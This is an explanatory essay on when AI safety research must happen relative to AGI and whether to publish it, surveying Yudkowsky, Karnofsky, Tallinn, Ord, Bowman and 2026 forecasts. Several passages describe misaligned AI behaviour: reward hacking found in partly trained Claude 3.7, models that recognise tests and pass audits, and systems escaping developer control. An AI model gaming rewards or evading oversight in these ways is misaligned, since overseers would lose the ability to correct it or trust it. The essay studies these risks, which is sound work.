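# When to Work on AI Safety and Whether to Publish the Results: Friendly AI in Parallel with AGI Research or Added at the End

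## What the two questions are and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Since at least 2001, people who expect someone to build one have argued about when the work of making it safe has to happen. Some hold that the safety theory must be ready before the machine, or that builders must develop the two together. Others expect to add safety once the machine exists. A second question is whether a researcher who finds a design that would make AGI safe should release it to everyone, including builders who have shown no sign of being careful.

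Friendly AI is the older name for the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. It applied the term to every system that can plan in the real world, including systems far more intelligent than any person. This scope ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI stays unintelligent or believes something false, because Yudkowsky expected them to fail in the long run.

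Most of this work is now called alignment, the attempt to make an AI system pursue what people actually want from it. AI safety is a slightly wider term because it also covers misuse, since a perfectly obedient system can still help a poisoner. Capability research makes AI systems more able, whatever anyone uses them for. The same result can count as both safety and capability research. For example, teaching a language model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also makes it a better product.

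### Timing in the field and timing in a project

"When" has two meanings in this dispute, and they are easily confused. It can refer to timing in the field, which is whether the research community has a theory of safety ready before anyone can build AGI. It can also refer to timing in a project, which is whether a developer builds safety into a particular system at the design stage, during training, or just before release.

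How soon safety research has to start depends partly on how early builders need the method. Suppose AGI becomes buildable *A* years from now, a safety method takes *S* years to work out, and builders have to put the method in *d* years before a system is finished. Research then has to start within *A* − *S* − *d* years. As an invented example, suppose *A* is 10 and *S* is 8. If the method goes in during the last half-year of training, the field has a year and a half to start. If it has to be in the design three years before completion, the field is already a year late.

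The stage of the project affects only *d*. An experiment in which safety works perfectly well as a last step is therefore weak evidence about whether the field can wait, because *S* is unknown and may be much larger than *d*. *S* may also shrink if better tools later speed up the research, and much of the case for waiting depends on that hope. Evidence that safety works best when it is added early is limited in the same way, because a builder can only add early what somebody has already invented.

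The two kinds of timing coincide in one case. If safety depended on which basic technique the field chose to spend decades refining, *d* would be decades long, and a builder who started caring about safety at the start of a project would still be too late.

### What Yudkowsky expected in 2001

Alex_Altair's summary on the Alignment Forum's wiki, *Creating Friendly AI*, repeats a claim from the 2001 text that the programming effort that goes into Friendliness should be small compared with the effort of creating AI. The original states this more strongly and with conditions. Yudkowsky expected even a project working as fast as possible toward superhuman AI to spend fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the system "by at least an order of magnitude" (a tenth or less). He presented this as a prediction of his own theory and had no project to measure.

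He concluded that if Friendliness takes so little extra effort, a careless project would gain little speed over its competitors by leaving it out, and differences in funding or talent would outweigh whatever it did gain. Researchers now use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Yudkowsky's estimate was in effect a forecast that this tax would be low.

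The conditions on the estimate matter more than the figure. He was counting hours of programming and was less optimistic about insight, since Friendly AI might need great depth of understanding, even compared with what AI itself needs. The estimate also assumed that computing power would be sufficient for AI but not hugely abundant. If it were hugely abundant, a builder could use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program and keeps the best, instead of designing the system by hand. Friendliness would then be somewhat harder to achieve and would take most of the programmers' effort, so a project that cheated on it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive competition among ten first-rank projects in that world, "but not a hundred".

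Yudkowsky did not think safety features could be added late just because they took little work. He set a timetable within a project, tying particular features to points in the AI's development. One of them, called external reference semantics, makes the system treat its stated goals as fallible guesses about what Friendliness is, so that it does not treat a correction from the programmers as an attack on those goals. According to Alex_Altair's summary, this feature becomes necessary once the AI can resist changes to its goals.

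He wanted Friendly AI to arrive shortly after computers first became fast enough for AI at all. He argued that more computing power reduces the ingenuity needed to build AI, but not the ingenuity needed to invent a theory of Friendliness. Delay therefore makes dangerous AI easier to build without making the safety problem any easier to solve.

### From 2008 to the dispute with funders

When Yudkowsky circulated the draft of a new chapter on AI and global risk, he described it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links to it from his 2001 text, *Creating Friendly AI*. In the published chapter, which appeared in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that nobody could wait until Friendliness was needed to invent it and then add it to a finished design, because the underlying techniques might leave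 no way to do so. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig took up the point in their widely used AI textbook, writing that he wanted friendliness "designed in from the start". Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* article was quoting those words by January 2013.

This is compatible with the estimate of 2001. A damp-proof course, for example, costs little to add while the bottom of the wall is being built but a great deal once the roof is on. But the emphasis had moved from how much effort Friendliness would take to when developers could still add it for that much effort.

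Funders raised the other kind of timing. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had to judge whether donors should support the Singularity Institute. In an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, he doubted that safety work done so far ahead of AGI would still be useful when AGI came (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn wanted the work done anyway. Karnofsky later published a long critique of the institute, and by September 2012 both Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had replied. Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft of the critique, granted that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He put the argument about "tool" AI, meaning AI that gives advice and takes no action of its own, in the second group.

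Other objections came from people who wanted AGI quickly. *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, a forum thread, includes questions that its compiler remembered people asking. One was whether AI is too urgent to delay for a guarantee of Friendliness, given that hundreds of thousands of people die every day. Another was why mainstream researchers did not consider Friendliness an issue.

Yudkowsky responded to the indifference by doing the work himself. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he told Karnofsky that civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and that he did not expect this to change. He planned next to write up the open problems as fast as possible, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook.

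### From goals in code to goals shaped by training

In his 2001 design, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write the AI's goal system. Friendliness was the only final goal, and every other goal, including self-improvement, mattered only because it served Friendliness. A programmer could identify the part of the system where Friendliness belonged.

A large neural network has no such part. It consists of a great many numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Engineers write the program that adjusts the weights, not the weights themselves. The program shows the network examples, measures its error, and nudges each weight to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Builders influence what the system ends up pursuing through the examples they choose and the behaviour they reward, then test the system to find out what it pursues.

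MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, current as of 2013, had already pointed out that many AI designs, including neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward), have no "slot" for a goal such as friendliness. Such a system would settle on some goal as it improved itself, but its makers might find that goal very hard to predict. MIRI also doubted that training on human moral judgments would easily solve the problem, and used a parable to explain why. Researchers train a machine on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of trees. It sorts the remaining photographs perfectly but does badly on new ones, because it has learned to distinguish cloudy days, when the tanks were photographed, from sunny days, when the trees were.

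Large trained networks have since become the main route towards AGI, which weakens the case for adding safety late in one way and strengthens it in another. It weakens the 2001 estimate of effort because training a network resembles directed evolution in the respect that worried Yudkowsky, with computation replacing most of the work he had assigned to human designers. It strengthens the case because a builder can change the behaviour of a network that already works by training it further, a kind of late addition that had no real counterpart in his scheme.

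### Where "the end" falls for a language model

Developers build a language model in stages and can address safety at any of them. At the design stage, they choose the architecture, the data sources and the model's purpose.

Pretraining comes next and is normally the largest stage. The model receives huge amounts of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Lowering the average error over trillions of tokens teaches the model grammar, facts and programming. It also teaches the model whatever the text contains about poisons and fraud, because that helps prediction too. Safety pretraining means changing the data at this stage, for example by removing dangerous text, rewriting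 it, or labelling it so that the model learns to tell good conduct from bad.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions or decline requests. Post-training trains it to do both. Builders train the model on sample conversations that show the behaviour they want. They also have people or other models compare its answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. Most safety training happens at this stage. Models also continue to gain capabilities after pretraining, because post-training includes much capability training, such as practice on coding and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

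At deployment, builders can add protection without changing the model's weights. They usually add a guard model, a separate and often smaller model that screens what users send or what the main model writes and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. They can also give the main model written instructions, have people monitor it, and limit who gets access.

"Adding safety at the end" can thus mean post-training a model after pretraining, or putting a guard model around a fully trained system. In the field's sense, it means starting the research once AGI exists. Developers also build models in series, so a fix that comes too late for one model can still go into the design of the next, provided the first hasn't done irreparable damage. People who disagree about timing often disagree about whether that condition will hold.

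### What there is to release

The second question is vague until we specify exactly what the researcher would share. The possibilities differ in how much the recipient would still need to add.

| What goes out | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | An account of what makes a design safe or unsafe | A system, and the engineering to apply the theory to it |
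| Training method | A recipe: the objective, the order of steps, the settings | A model, data and computing power |
| Data | Examples to train on, or lists of material to leave out | A model and a training run |
| Software tools | Code for testing, filtering or monitoring | A model to use it on |
| Model weights | The trained model itself | Computers to run it |

Only the last row of the table involves releasing a working AI system. A company can publish the method and examples it used to train a model to refuse dangerous requests while keeping the model on its own servers. It can also release the weights and say almost nothing about how it made the model safe. The distinction is slightly less clear for guard models, which have weights of their own, but whoever downloads one gets a text checker and not the system it checks. Releasing a safety method does not require releasing a capable model,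 so people can object to open weights and still support publishing safety research.

The upper rows carry their own risks. An information hazard is a danger created by spreading true information. A collection of prompts that defeat safety training is one example, because it is as useful to attackers as to people trying to fix the model. Safety theory can also advance capabilities. *Creating Friendly AI* takes its account of how an AI would work from another of Yudkowsky's texts, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, so readers who traced the safety theory to its foundations would find a theory of how to build an AI.

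Yudkowsky favoured openness in 2001. He reasoned that if money came to matter more than talent in AI, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a workable theory of Friendliness, and his institute tried to spread the paper as widely as possible. He opposed making any theory compulsory because he expected legislators to choose an unworkable one. People worried more about source code than about theory. One question in the forum thread was whether a Friendly AI project should be open source, so that outsiders could check that nobody was hijacking it to rule the universe. Another was whether leaked code would help a less scrupulous team set off a runaway unfriendly AI.

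## Arguments about whether safety theory must come before AGI

The argument for working out safety theory before AGI is that the research takes long enough, and the deadline is firm enough, that anyone who waits will miss it. It depends on five premises.

1. Unsafe AGI may be easier to build than safe AGI, so the first AGI will probably be unsafe unless its builders already know how to make a safe one.
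2. The first AGI may leave no time for correction.
3. Some steps of the research must follow one another, so extra staff cannot make up a late start.
4. Researchers can already do work that will apply to whatever kind of AGI someone eventually builds.
5. Nobody will have tools, well before the deadline, that can redo the early work in a fraction of the time.

Advocates usually state premises 1 to 3 and leave the other two unspoken.

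Building a safe AGI requires solving every problem involved in building an unsafe one, plus any that are specific to safety. The extra work may be small, as Yudkowsky forecast in 2001, but builders can't do it without knowing what it involves.

Premise 2 separates AGI from ordinary machines. Engineers normally find a design's flaws by running it, but that fails if the first serious error prevents a second attempt. The usual scenario is a "hard takeoff", a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it, too fast for anyone to react.

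### The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn

In the phone call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published in 2011, Karnofsky began with premise 4. He said that designing safety tools for AGI then seemed a bit like designing Facebook before the Internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at a double-digit percentage. He compared the situation to that of a person with a terminal disease, who tries to find a cure whether or not the moment is ideal.

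Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, doubted the whole comparison. He thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened, and that the actions people associate with defusing the bomb might set it off. Karnofsky objected more mildly that people can know so little about bombs that their ideas are of no use to the bomb squad, and that they should then put their effort into something else.

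By 15 June Karnofsky had a more general argument, aimed at premise 5. If knowledge will be useful only in the far future, someone will probably have built a tool by then that produces it much more efficiently, making the early work moot. He had in mind narrow AI, meaning a system that is very capable in one domain. He thought that aiming for knowledge that becomes useful only when society can create AGI would almost guarantee this outcome. One of his examples was an AI that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and would quickly surpass everything the Singularity Institute had written. He also described a cruder possibility, in which a team with powerful AI takes control of the world's resources and stops all rival projects.

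Tallinn replied on 21 June that nobody could just postulate such a team, any more than they should postulate an asteroid strike that afternoon. Anyone who wanted to rely on such a team needed a plausible account of how it would come about. In his experience, the developers of narrow AI were mostly unaware of the safety problem. He gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades (by 2031). He thought its arrival would be irreversible, so he did not think people should wait for their tools to improve.

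Karnofsky found the 10% figure reasonable and said it was not a key point of disagreement. He had used "far" to mean distance in technology more than in years. His argument therefore depends on the order of inventions. Even if AGI were five years away, the right research tool arriving in the third year would make today's theory moot.

Much of the remaining correspondence concerned premise 1. Karnofsky expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps. The program would run through the possible actions, predict the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, score the outcomes against what the user wanted, and report the best action, but it would take no action itself. He considered this the natural form for software and saw no need for Friendliness theory to make it safe. He worried instead about a greedy or malicious owner, who would have no use for the theory.

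Tallinn agreed that such a system was possible but thought it unstable. A programmer could turn it into an agent with a short loop that asks for the best action and performs it, and its owners would be tempted to ask it for improvements to its own code. He said that for this kind of AGI to be an argument against the institute's work, Karnofsky would have to show that the advisory system would almost certainly come first, that its predictions would have no side effects, that people were unlikely to use it to build another kind of AGI, and that none of the institute's current work could apply to it. Tallinn put the chance that all of these were true below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position but that Tallinn had captured his major intuitions.

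Both men have been partly right so far. Language models began as pure predictors, much as Karnofsky imagined, and useful AI tools have arrived before AGI, including systems that developers now use for alignment research. But developers then trained the predictors to run software and act on their own instead of only giving advice, and they did so without the high confidence in safety that Karnofsky expected people to insist on first.

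### How early the tools would have to arrive

Karnofsky's argument depends on how long before AGI the decisive tools would appear, which he did not specify. Suppose, for example, that a safety theory needs 15 years of successive steps at today's pace and that AGI is 10 years away. Without the tools, the theory would arrive five years after AGI. Suppose also that the tools eventually speed up the research tenfold.

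| Tools arrive | Progress by AGI if research starts now | Progress by AGI if research waits for the tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years before AGI | 8 + 20 = 28 years | 20 years |
| 1 year before AGI | 9 + 10 = 19 years | 10 years |
| 6 months before AGI | 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 years | 5 years |

If researchers have fast tools for two years, they finish the theory in time whether or not anyone worked on it beforehand, so the early work is moot in the sense Karnofsky meant. If they have the tools for only six months, they finish too late even if they started on the theory at once. Starting early changes the outcome only in the middle row.

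As before, let *A* be the years until AGI and *S* the years the theory needs. If tools multiply the pace of research by *k* for the last *t* years, researchers who start immediately make (*A* − *t*) + *kt* years of progress before AGI. They finish the theory in time if *t* is at least (*S* − *A*) / (*k* − 1), which is 5/9 of a year here, or just under seven months. Researchers who wait for the tools make only *kt* years of progress, so they need the tools at least 18 months before AGI. In this example, starting early therefore determines whether the theory is finished in time if the tools arrive between about seven and 18 months before AGI.

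The example favours early work by counting all of it as useful. If half of the early effort goes into problems that turn out not to matter, the middle row falls to 4.5 + 10 = 14.5 years and the theory is late again. Karnofsky's and Amodei's doubts about premise 4 therefore weaken the case for starting early, even where the timing supports it.

It also optimistically assumes that the tools make the slowest chain of steps in the research ten times faster. A tool that only lets a field do ten times as many things at once may not do this.

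### Serial and parallel research

Some research can be divided among many people, as when ten people check a thousand test questions much faster than one person could. Other research is serial, meaning that nobody can begin a step until someone has finished the one before. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the final equations, and a hundred more physicists probably couldn't have cut this to a month.

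Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety theory takes 300 person-years of work. Researchers can divide 280 of these freely among themselves, but the other 20 must be done in sequence. A staff of 28 would finish the divisible part in ten years and a staff of 280 in one year, but the sequential part would take 20 years in both cases. Beyond a certain staff size, hiring more people would not complete the theory any sooner.

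People disagree about whether alignment is mostly work that can be done in parallel or work that has to be done in sequence. Experiments on the behaviour of existing models are easy to divide among researchers. Finding the right concepts for describing what a mind is aiming at looks much more serial, especially if the field has to discard its first few sets of concepts.

A common defence of capability research is that some of it advances safety more than it advances AI, and so does good on balance. This defence fails if the bottleneck is the part of safety research that must be done in sequence. If the capability work brings AGI two years nearer, researchers have two fewer years for those sequential steps, and no amount of research that can be divided among people makes up for the loss. The defence regains some force if researchers need advanced systems to find the right concepts, because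 they could not then get far through the sequence without those systems.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord counted serial depth as a reason to start early, but he was less certain of it than of any other factor he discussed. He wrote that deep research may form a long pipeline, like building a skyscraper, where each storey must be finished before the next is started. However, the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most. If alignment theory resembles those examples, premise 3 is true but has little effect on when to begin.

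Automating research does not remove the limit, though it may raise it a great deal. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, criticised standard growth models for treating research as endlessly divisible. He gave the example of a robot factory whose productivity could not be doubled in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers worked on it, because somebody has to identify each improvement, install it and test it before the next round can begin.

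In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities, the total research inputs and the inputs that people know how to use at once. He calls the knowledge that determines the second quantity parallelization technology, which includes simulators that run many tests side by side and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress can explode as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and below a certain rate of improvement, research speeds up but doesn't keep accelerating indefinitely.

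Trammell was writing about technology in general and AI research in particular, but the same limit should apply to safety research. Suppose the tools in the earlier example multiply the number of researchers by ten but only double the speed of the successive steps. Then *k* is 2, and the tools have to arrive five years before AGI instead of seven months, which would badly weaken the case for waiting.

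But the limit also slows the builders of more capable AI, which may give safety researchers more time to use the tools. Which side is slowed more depends on whose work is more serial, and nobody seems to have measured that. Trammell also described ways for AI researchers to speed up research without becoming more numerous. Each copy could become a better judge of which ideas are worth pursuing, and developers could eventually make the copies more varied in how they think. Those gains would speed up serial steps too, so his argument doesn't show that *k* can't be large.

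### Which work is worth doing early

Ord's main reason for delaying work was what he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that the danger lay in another part of AI, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

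He gave serial depth as one of four considerations against this. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens, because the field spends less time heading the wrong way. Self-improvement, such as training or better organisation, brings benefits over all the years that remain. Early work can also help the movement grow. An hour of recruiting in the early years might produce a hundred hours of labour later, although a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse.

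Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on direction, training and growth, and leave most direct research until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. He accepted this early technical work mainly because it makes later work better or more plentiful. This reason differs from the lead-time argument, and it holds even if the early results themselves turn out to be useless.

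Ord based his advice on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, long enough that it was hard to foresee which work would help and that recruits could recruit others. The decade he set aside for preparation ended in 2024. By Ord's reasoning, anyone who now expects AGI within a few years should conclude that the time for direct research has come, because there is little time left to postpone it. Someone who still expects AGI around 2050 is in roughly the same position as Ord was in 2014.

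### Proceeding without a full theory

For people who believe that AGI is close and the theory is far from finished, the lead-time argument, if sound, may leave no advice except to stop building. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman offered an alternative for developers who do not expect the industry to stop. He compared it to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

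A developer following the plan starts with a pretrained model and fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points during training, researchers audit the model with many methods in parallel, such as looking inside the network for signs of deception and prompting it in ways that take it out of its usual assistant role. When an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training data or the rewards, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, then release the model and keep monitoring it. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

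Bowman thought it unlikely that researchers would soon have a theory deep enough to predict whether a given attempt at alignment would succeed, and he expected competition and limited regulation to prevent developers from waiting for one before building early AGI. But he thought they could probably detect a dangerously misaligned system before it did irreparable harm, provided it was not far above human ability. He also thought that existing training methods could produce an adequately aligned system. He therefore rejected premise 2 for AI at about the level of human experts.

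As evidence, Bowman cited Anthropic's evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, which had found reward hacking on coding tasks, where the model earned its reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the fine-tuning. Bowman also wrote that Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. The Claude example shows the loop of testing and fixing working on a mild fault. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic would also have no record of a fault that no test could catch.

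The plan depends heavily on having several different tests. Suppose, for illustration, that each test misses a misaligned model 30% of the time and that the misses are independent. Two tests will both miss it 9% of the time, while six will all miss it about 0.07% of the time. If ten training attempts in a row produce misaligned models, the chance that at least one slips through is about 61% with two tests and 0.7% with six. Bowman similarly warned that with only two or three bumpers, an unlucky developer might be fooled after a handful of attempts, whereas an excellent full set might survive thousands. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a model that can tell when people are testing it may pass all six tests for the same reason. Bowman therefore wanted other researchers to train deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the whole set.

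Bowman said explicitly that the plan stops working once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, because existing methods may no longer align them and a model may find ways around the tests that no human tester imagined. He hoped that developers would by then have trustworthy AI systems that could do research and speed up the safety work. The lead-time argument still applies, but with a later deadline. Somebody still has to produce a better understanding before strongly superhuman AI arrives. The time available, *t* in the notation used earlier, is the gap between the first AI systems good enough to help with that research and the first systems too capable for the bumpers.

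### Whether there would be a second try

An online essay, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues against this kind of optimism even on the assumption that alignment is relatively easy. The title refers to a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows a range of views on how hard alignment is, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had written that he does not expect developers to fail if alignment only requires training away easily detectable bad behaviour.

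The essay replies with an example from the history of steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot's vehicle had no brakes, and he allegedly drove it into a wall. Decades of experience with pumps had not exposed the problem because stationary pumps don't need brakes. Similarly, a developer might align a model slightly too weak to be dangerous, scale it up, and find a fault that a little tinkering would fix if the new model couldn't already escape the developer's control. The essay also describes a developer who knows how to do the easy alignment work but skips it to stay ahead of a competitor. Safety theory, whenever it was developed, would help in that case only if the developer was willing to spend time applying it.

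Commenters on the essay rejected its version of premise 2. One argued that developers train many smaller systems before a large one of similar design, so superintelligence would not arrive as suddenly as a vehicle among pumps, and that the possibility of a new fatal fault at any step doesn't make one likely at every step. Another suggested that corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, might be fairly easy to instill even in a superintelligence, in which case the outcome would not depend on a single attempt.

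The comment about likelihood is a fair criticism of the essay's title, which in full says that people would "likely" die. It is a weaker objection to developing theory early, because the case for doing so requires only a serious chance that some step is the wrong one and no way to tell in advance which. A good theory would identify that step in advance, which trial and error can't do for a kind of fault that has never occurred.

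### How much time is left

The fastest of the recent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

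This was a sudden change from Lifland's own earlier median of around 2030 for the superhuman researcher. The biggest cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. It allowed for anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, which is a wide range on which to base a date. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

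The slow forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, months before METR's report. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median year for AGI was 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

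Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different definitions. An AI could replace the researchers at one company well before it outperformed leading experts across most of the economy. Wording alone can move an answer by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts saw an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The answers date from December 2024, and the survey's authors could not fully explain the difference.

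Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) had underestimated its speed the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. But 18 months is a short record, and a forecaster who is right about the next year's systems can still be wrong about when AI will outdo experts at nearly everything. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), agreed with the direction of the AI Futures update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

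The two forecasts lead to opposite conclusions in the invented example. If the deadline were the end of 2027, even a tenfold speed-up starting the day Lifland and colleagues published would yield only about 11 of the 15 years of work. If it were 2050, researchers who started now would finish in 2041 without any help from tools. But a superhuman researcher is also the kind of tool that Karnofsky and Bowman hoped for, so its arrival is not quite the deadline, and the time that follows matters as much as the date. Thezvi expects that time to be short, because the same system can build its own successor. Lifland and colleagues add that companies are not on track to align such a system. If that is right, safety researchers could not rely on its help.

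Safety theory shows little sign of catching up with capabilities. Pariser (2026) reports in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* that most people at The Curve, an October 2026 conference of AI researchers, executives and activists in Berkeley, seemed to agree that the hardest problems, such as keeping AI under human control, had seen no great advance, while progress in capabilities still felt "blistering". Thezvi concludes that people need more time, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A pause would lengthen *A* directly, and is the only response that helps whichever kind of research turns out to be the bottleneck.

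Long research programmes can be worthwhile even if AGI may arrive soon. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before a 15-year programme can finish should halve the programme's expected value, but it would still be worth more than a quick project with a third of the programme's full value. Thezvi similarly argues that a plan is bad if it would take too long to work should AGI arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AGI not arrive by then.

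## Arguments about whether safety can be attached to a finished design

Even if researchers finish a theory of safety before AGI arrives, builders may be unable to apply it to the systems they already have. This dispute is about *d*, the earlier notation for how many years before completion a safety method has to go in. Yudkowsky's best-known statement on it is in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), where he wrote that Friendly AI is not a module that someone could invent when it is needed and "bolt on to an existing, polished design which is otherwise completely unchanged".

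Taken literally, that sentence rules out little. A builder might still add safety late by using a method that researchers had prepared years before, or by changing the design at the same time. But Yudkowsky then made the stronger claim that the leading techniques of the day might be entirely unsuitable for building a Friendly AI.

His two examples were neural networks and evolutionary programming. Neural networks are opaque, so users cannot tell how the networks reach a decision, and they are hard to make transparent afterwards. Evolutionary programming, the kind of directed evolution he had worried about in 2001, produces code that usually does what its makers want under the conditions they tested but may also do something else. Yudkowsky's version of Friendly AI had to rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, so a technique that preserves the goal only approximately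 would not suit it, even after decades of refinement.

He compared the danger to the Y2K problem. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and by the late 1990s many working programs depended on that choice and were expensive to repair. He feared that AI research would produce a set of powerful, public techniques that combine to produce an unfriendly AI but are useless for a Friendly one unless the field redoes three decades of work.

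The Y2K comparison also gives some support to the view that safety can be added to a finished design, because the repairs mostly worked. Engineers fixed finished systems late and against a deadline. They knew exactly what the fault was and could read the code to find it, but they would have neither advantage with a neural network.

In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why it matters who chooses the design. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program carries out even simple multiplication, but engineers make chips that multiply reliably because they pick designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer does not need to be able to tell whether an arbitrary structure would support 30-ton vehicles, only to design one bridge that will. Someone who has to make a finished AI safe cannot choose the design and must analyse whatever the builders produced.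 However, the mathematical result is about programs in general, so it doesn't show that any particular AI cannot be analysed.

In his essay *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky also rejected the idea of a naturally selfish AI with a separate conscience module that overrides its impulses. He argued that an AI has no impulses apart from its program, so the builder should make the conscience the thing that decides. This is a good reply to anyone who expects every AI to want freedom. It is weaker against a builder whose finished system already makes decisions by some other rule, because that system has tendencies that an added part could restrain.

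### Errors that add up over many self-modifications

Yudkowsky insists on exact goals because of a probability argument he made most plainly in 2013. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala had urged the Singularity Institute (SI) to support work on imperfect safeguards for imperfect AGI. Yudkowsky replied that small risks to an AI's goals would accumulate as it modified itself, until failure was practically certain.

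Suppose an AI modifies itself *n* times, and each modification has an independent chance *p* of corrupting its goals. Its goals survive one modification with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that they are corrupted at some point is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so it depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of corruptions. For a billion modifications, the results are as follows:

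| Chance of corruption per modification | Expected corruptions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Yudkowsky wrote that *any* such probability would sum to about 1 over a billion modifications. This is an overstatement, because the total risk stays tiny if the risk per modification is small enough, as the last row shows. However, no ordinary test could establish that the risk was so small. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a trillion, an engineer would need about three trillion trials without a failure. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the problem with something closer to proof. A computer chip is highly deterministic, so an AI might be able to verify each change to its code before making it, and the changes would then no longer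 carry separate risks.

This remedy works by removing the independence that the formula assumes. Suppose a checker must approve every modification and has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets corrupted goals through. A checker without the flaw lets none through, so the AI's chance of failure is at most 1%, whether it modifies itself ten times or ten billion times. The programmers still have to get the checker right before the AI starts to rely on it.

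The risk may also change over time. If it starts at 1% and halves with each modification because the AI becomes more careful, the total risk never exceeds about 2%. This helps only if the AI's goals are still intact while its skill improves. An AI whose goals had already changed would use the same skill to protect the new ones.

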